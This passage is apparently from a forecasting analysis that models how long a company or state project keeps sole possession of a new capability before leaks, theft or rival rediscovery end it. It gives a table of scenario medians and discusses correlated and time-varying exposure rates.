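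| Company, all rates doubled | 3.5 months | 2.4 months |
| Company, AI workers cut leaks to 0.1 | 10 months | 5 months |
| Company, no espionage or theft | 9 months | 6 months |
| Company, rediscovery at 2.8 | 7 months | 2.7 months |
| State project, all rates halved | 4.6 years | 3.1 years |
| State project, all rates doubled | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| State project, rediscovery at 1.4 | 2.3 years | 5 months |

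Perfect protection against theft would give the company sole access to the capability for only about a month longer, because rivals would soon develop it themselves. Replacing most of the staff with AI would keep the secret longer but would not slow the rivals down. A state project without a large lead would have sole access for about as long as a company would.

Adding the rates can mislead if the causes of exposure share a source. A careless company is likely to have more leaks, weaker defenses against spies and more accidents. Suppose half of all companies are careful, with a total exposure rate of 0.4 per year, and half are careless, with a rate of 2. The average is still 1.2, but the median time until exposure rises from 7 months to more than 8. The chance that a secret lasts three years rises from 3 percent to 15 percent, because almost all the secrets that last that long belong to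 careful companies.

Exposure can also speed up rediscovery, because news of a capability encourages rivals to look for it. If exposure doubled the rate at which rivals rediscover the state project's capability, the project's median period of exclusive possession would fall from 1.5 years to 1.4. The effect is small because a rival would often already have the capability by the time the secret came out.

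Rates may also change over time. A rival six months behind is unlikely to catch up in the first week. But a constant total rate of 1.7 per year gives a 13 percent chance that exclusive possession ends within a month and an 18 percent chance that it lasts more than a year. With one steady competitor, both figures should probably be lower.

The exposure rate might rise over time if a government first kept a new system in a laboratory and then gave it to more and more agencies. If the rate started at 0.1 and rose by 0.2 each year, the median time to exposure would be 2.2 years, almost the same as with a constant rate of 0.3. But the chance of keeping the secret for five years would be 5 percent instead of 22 percent.
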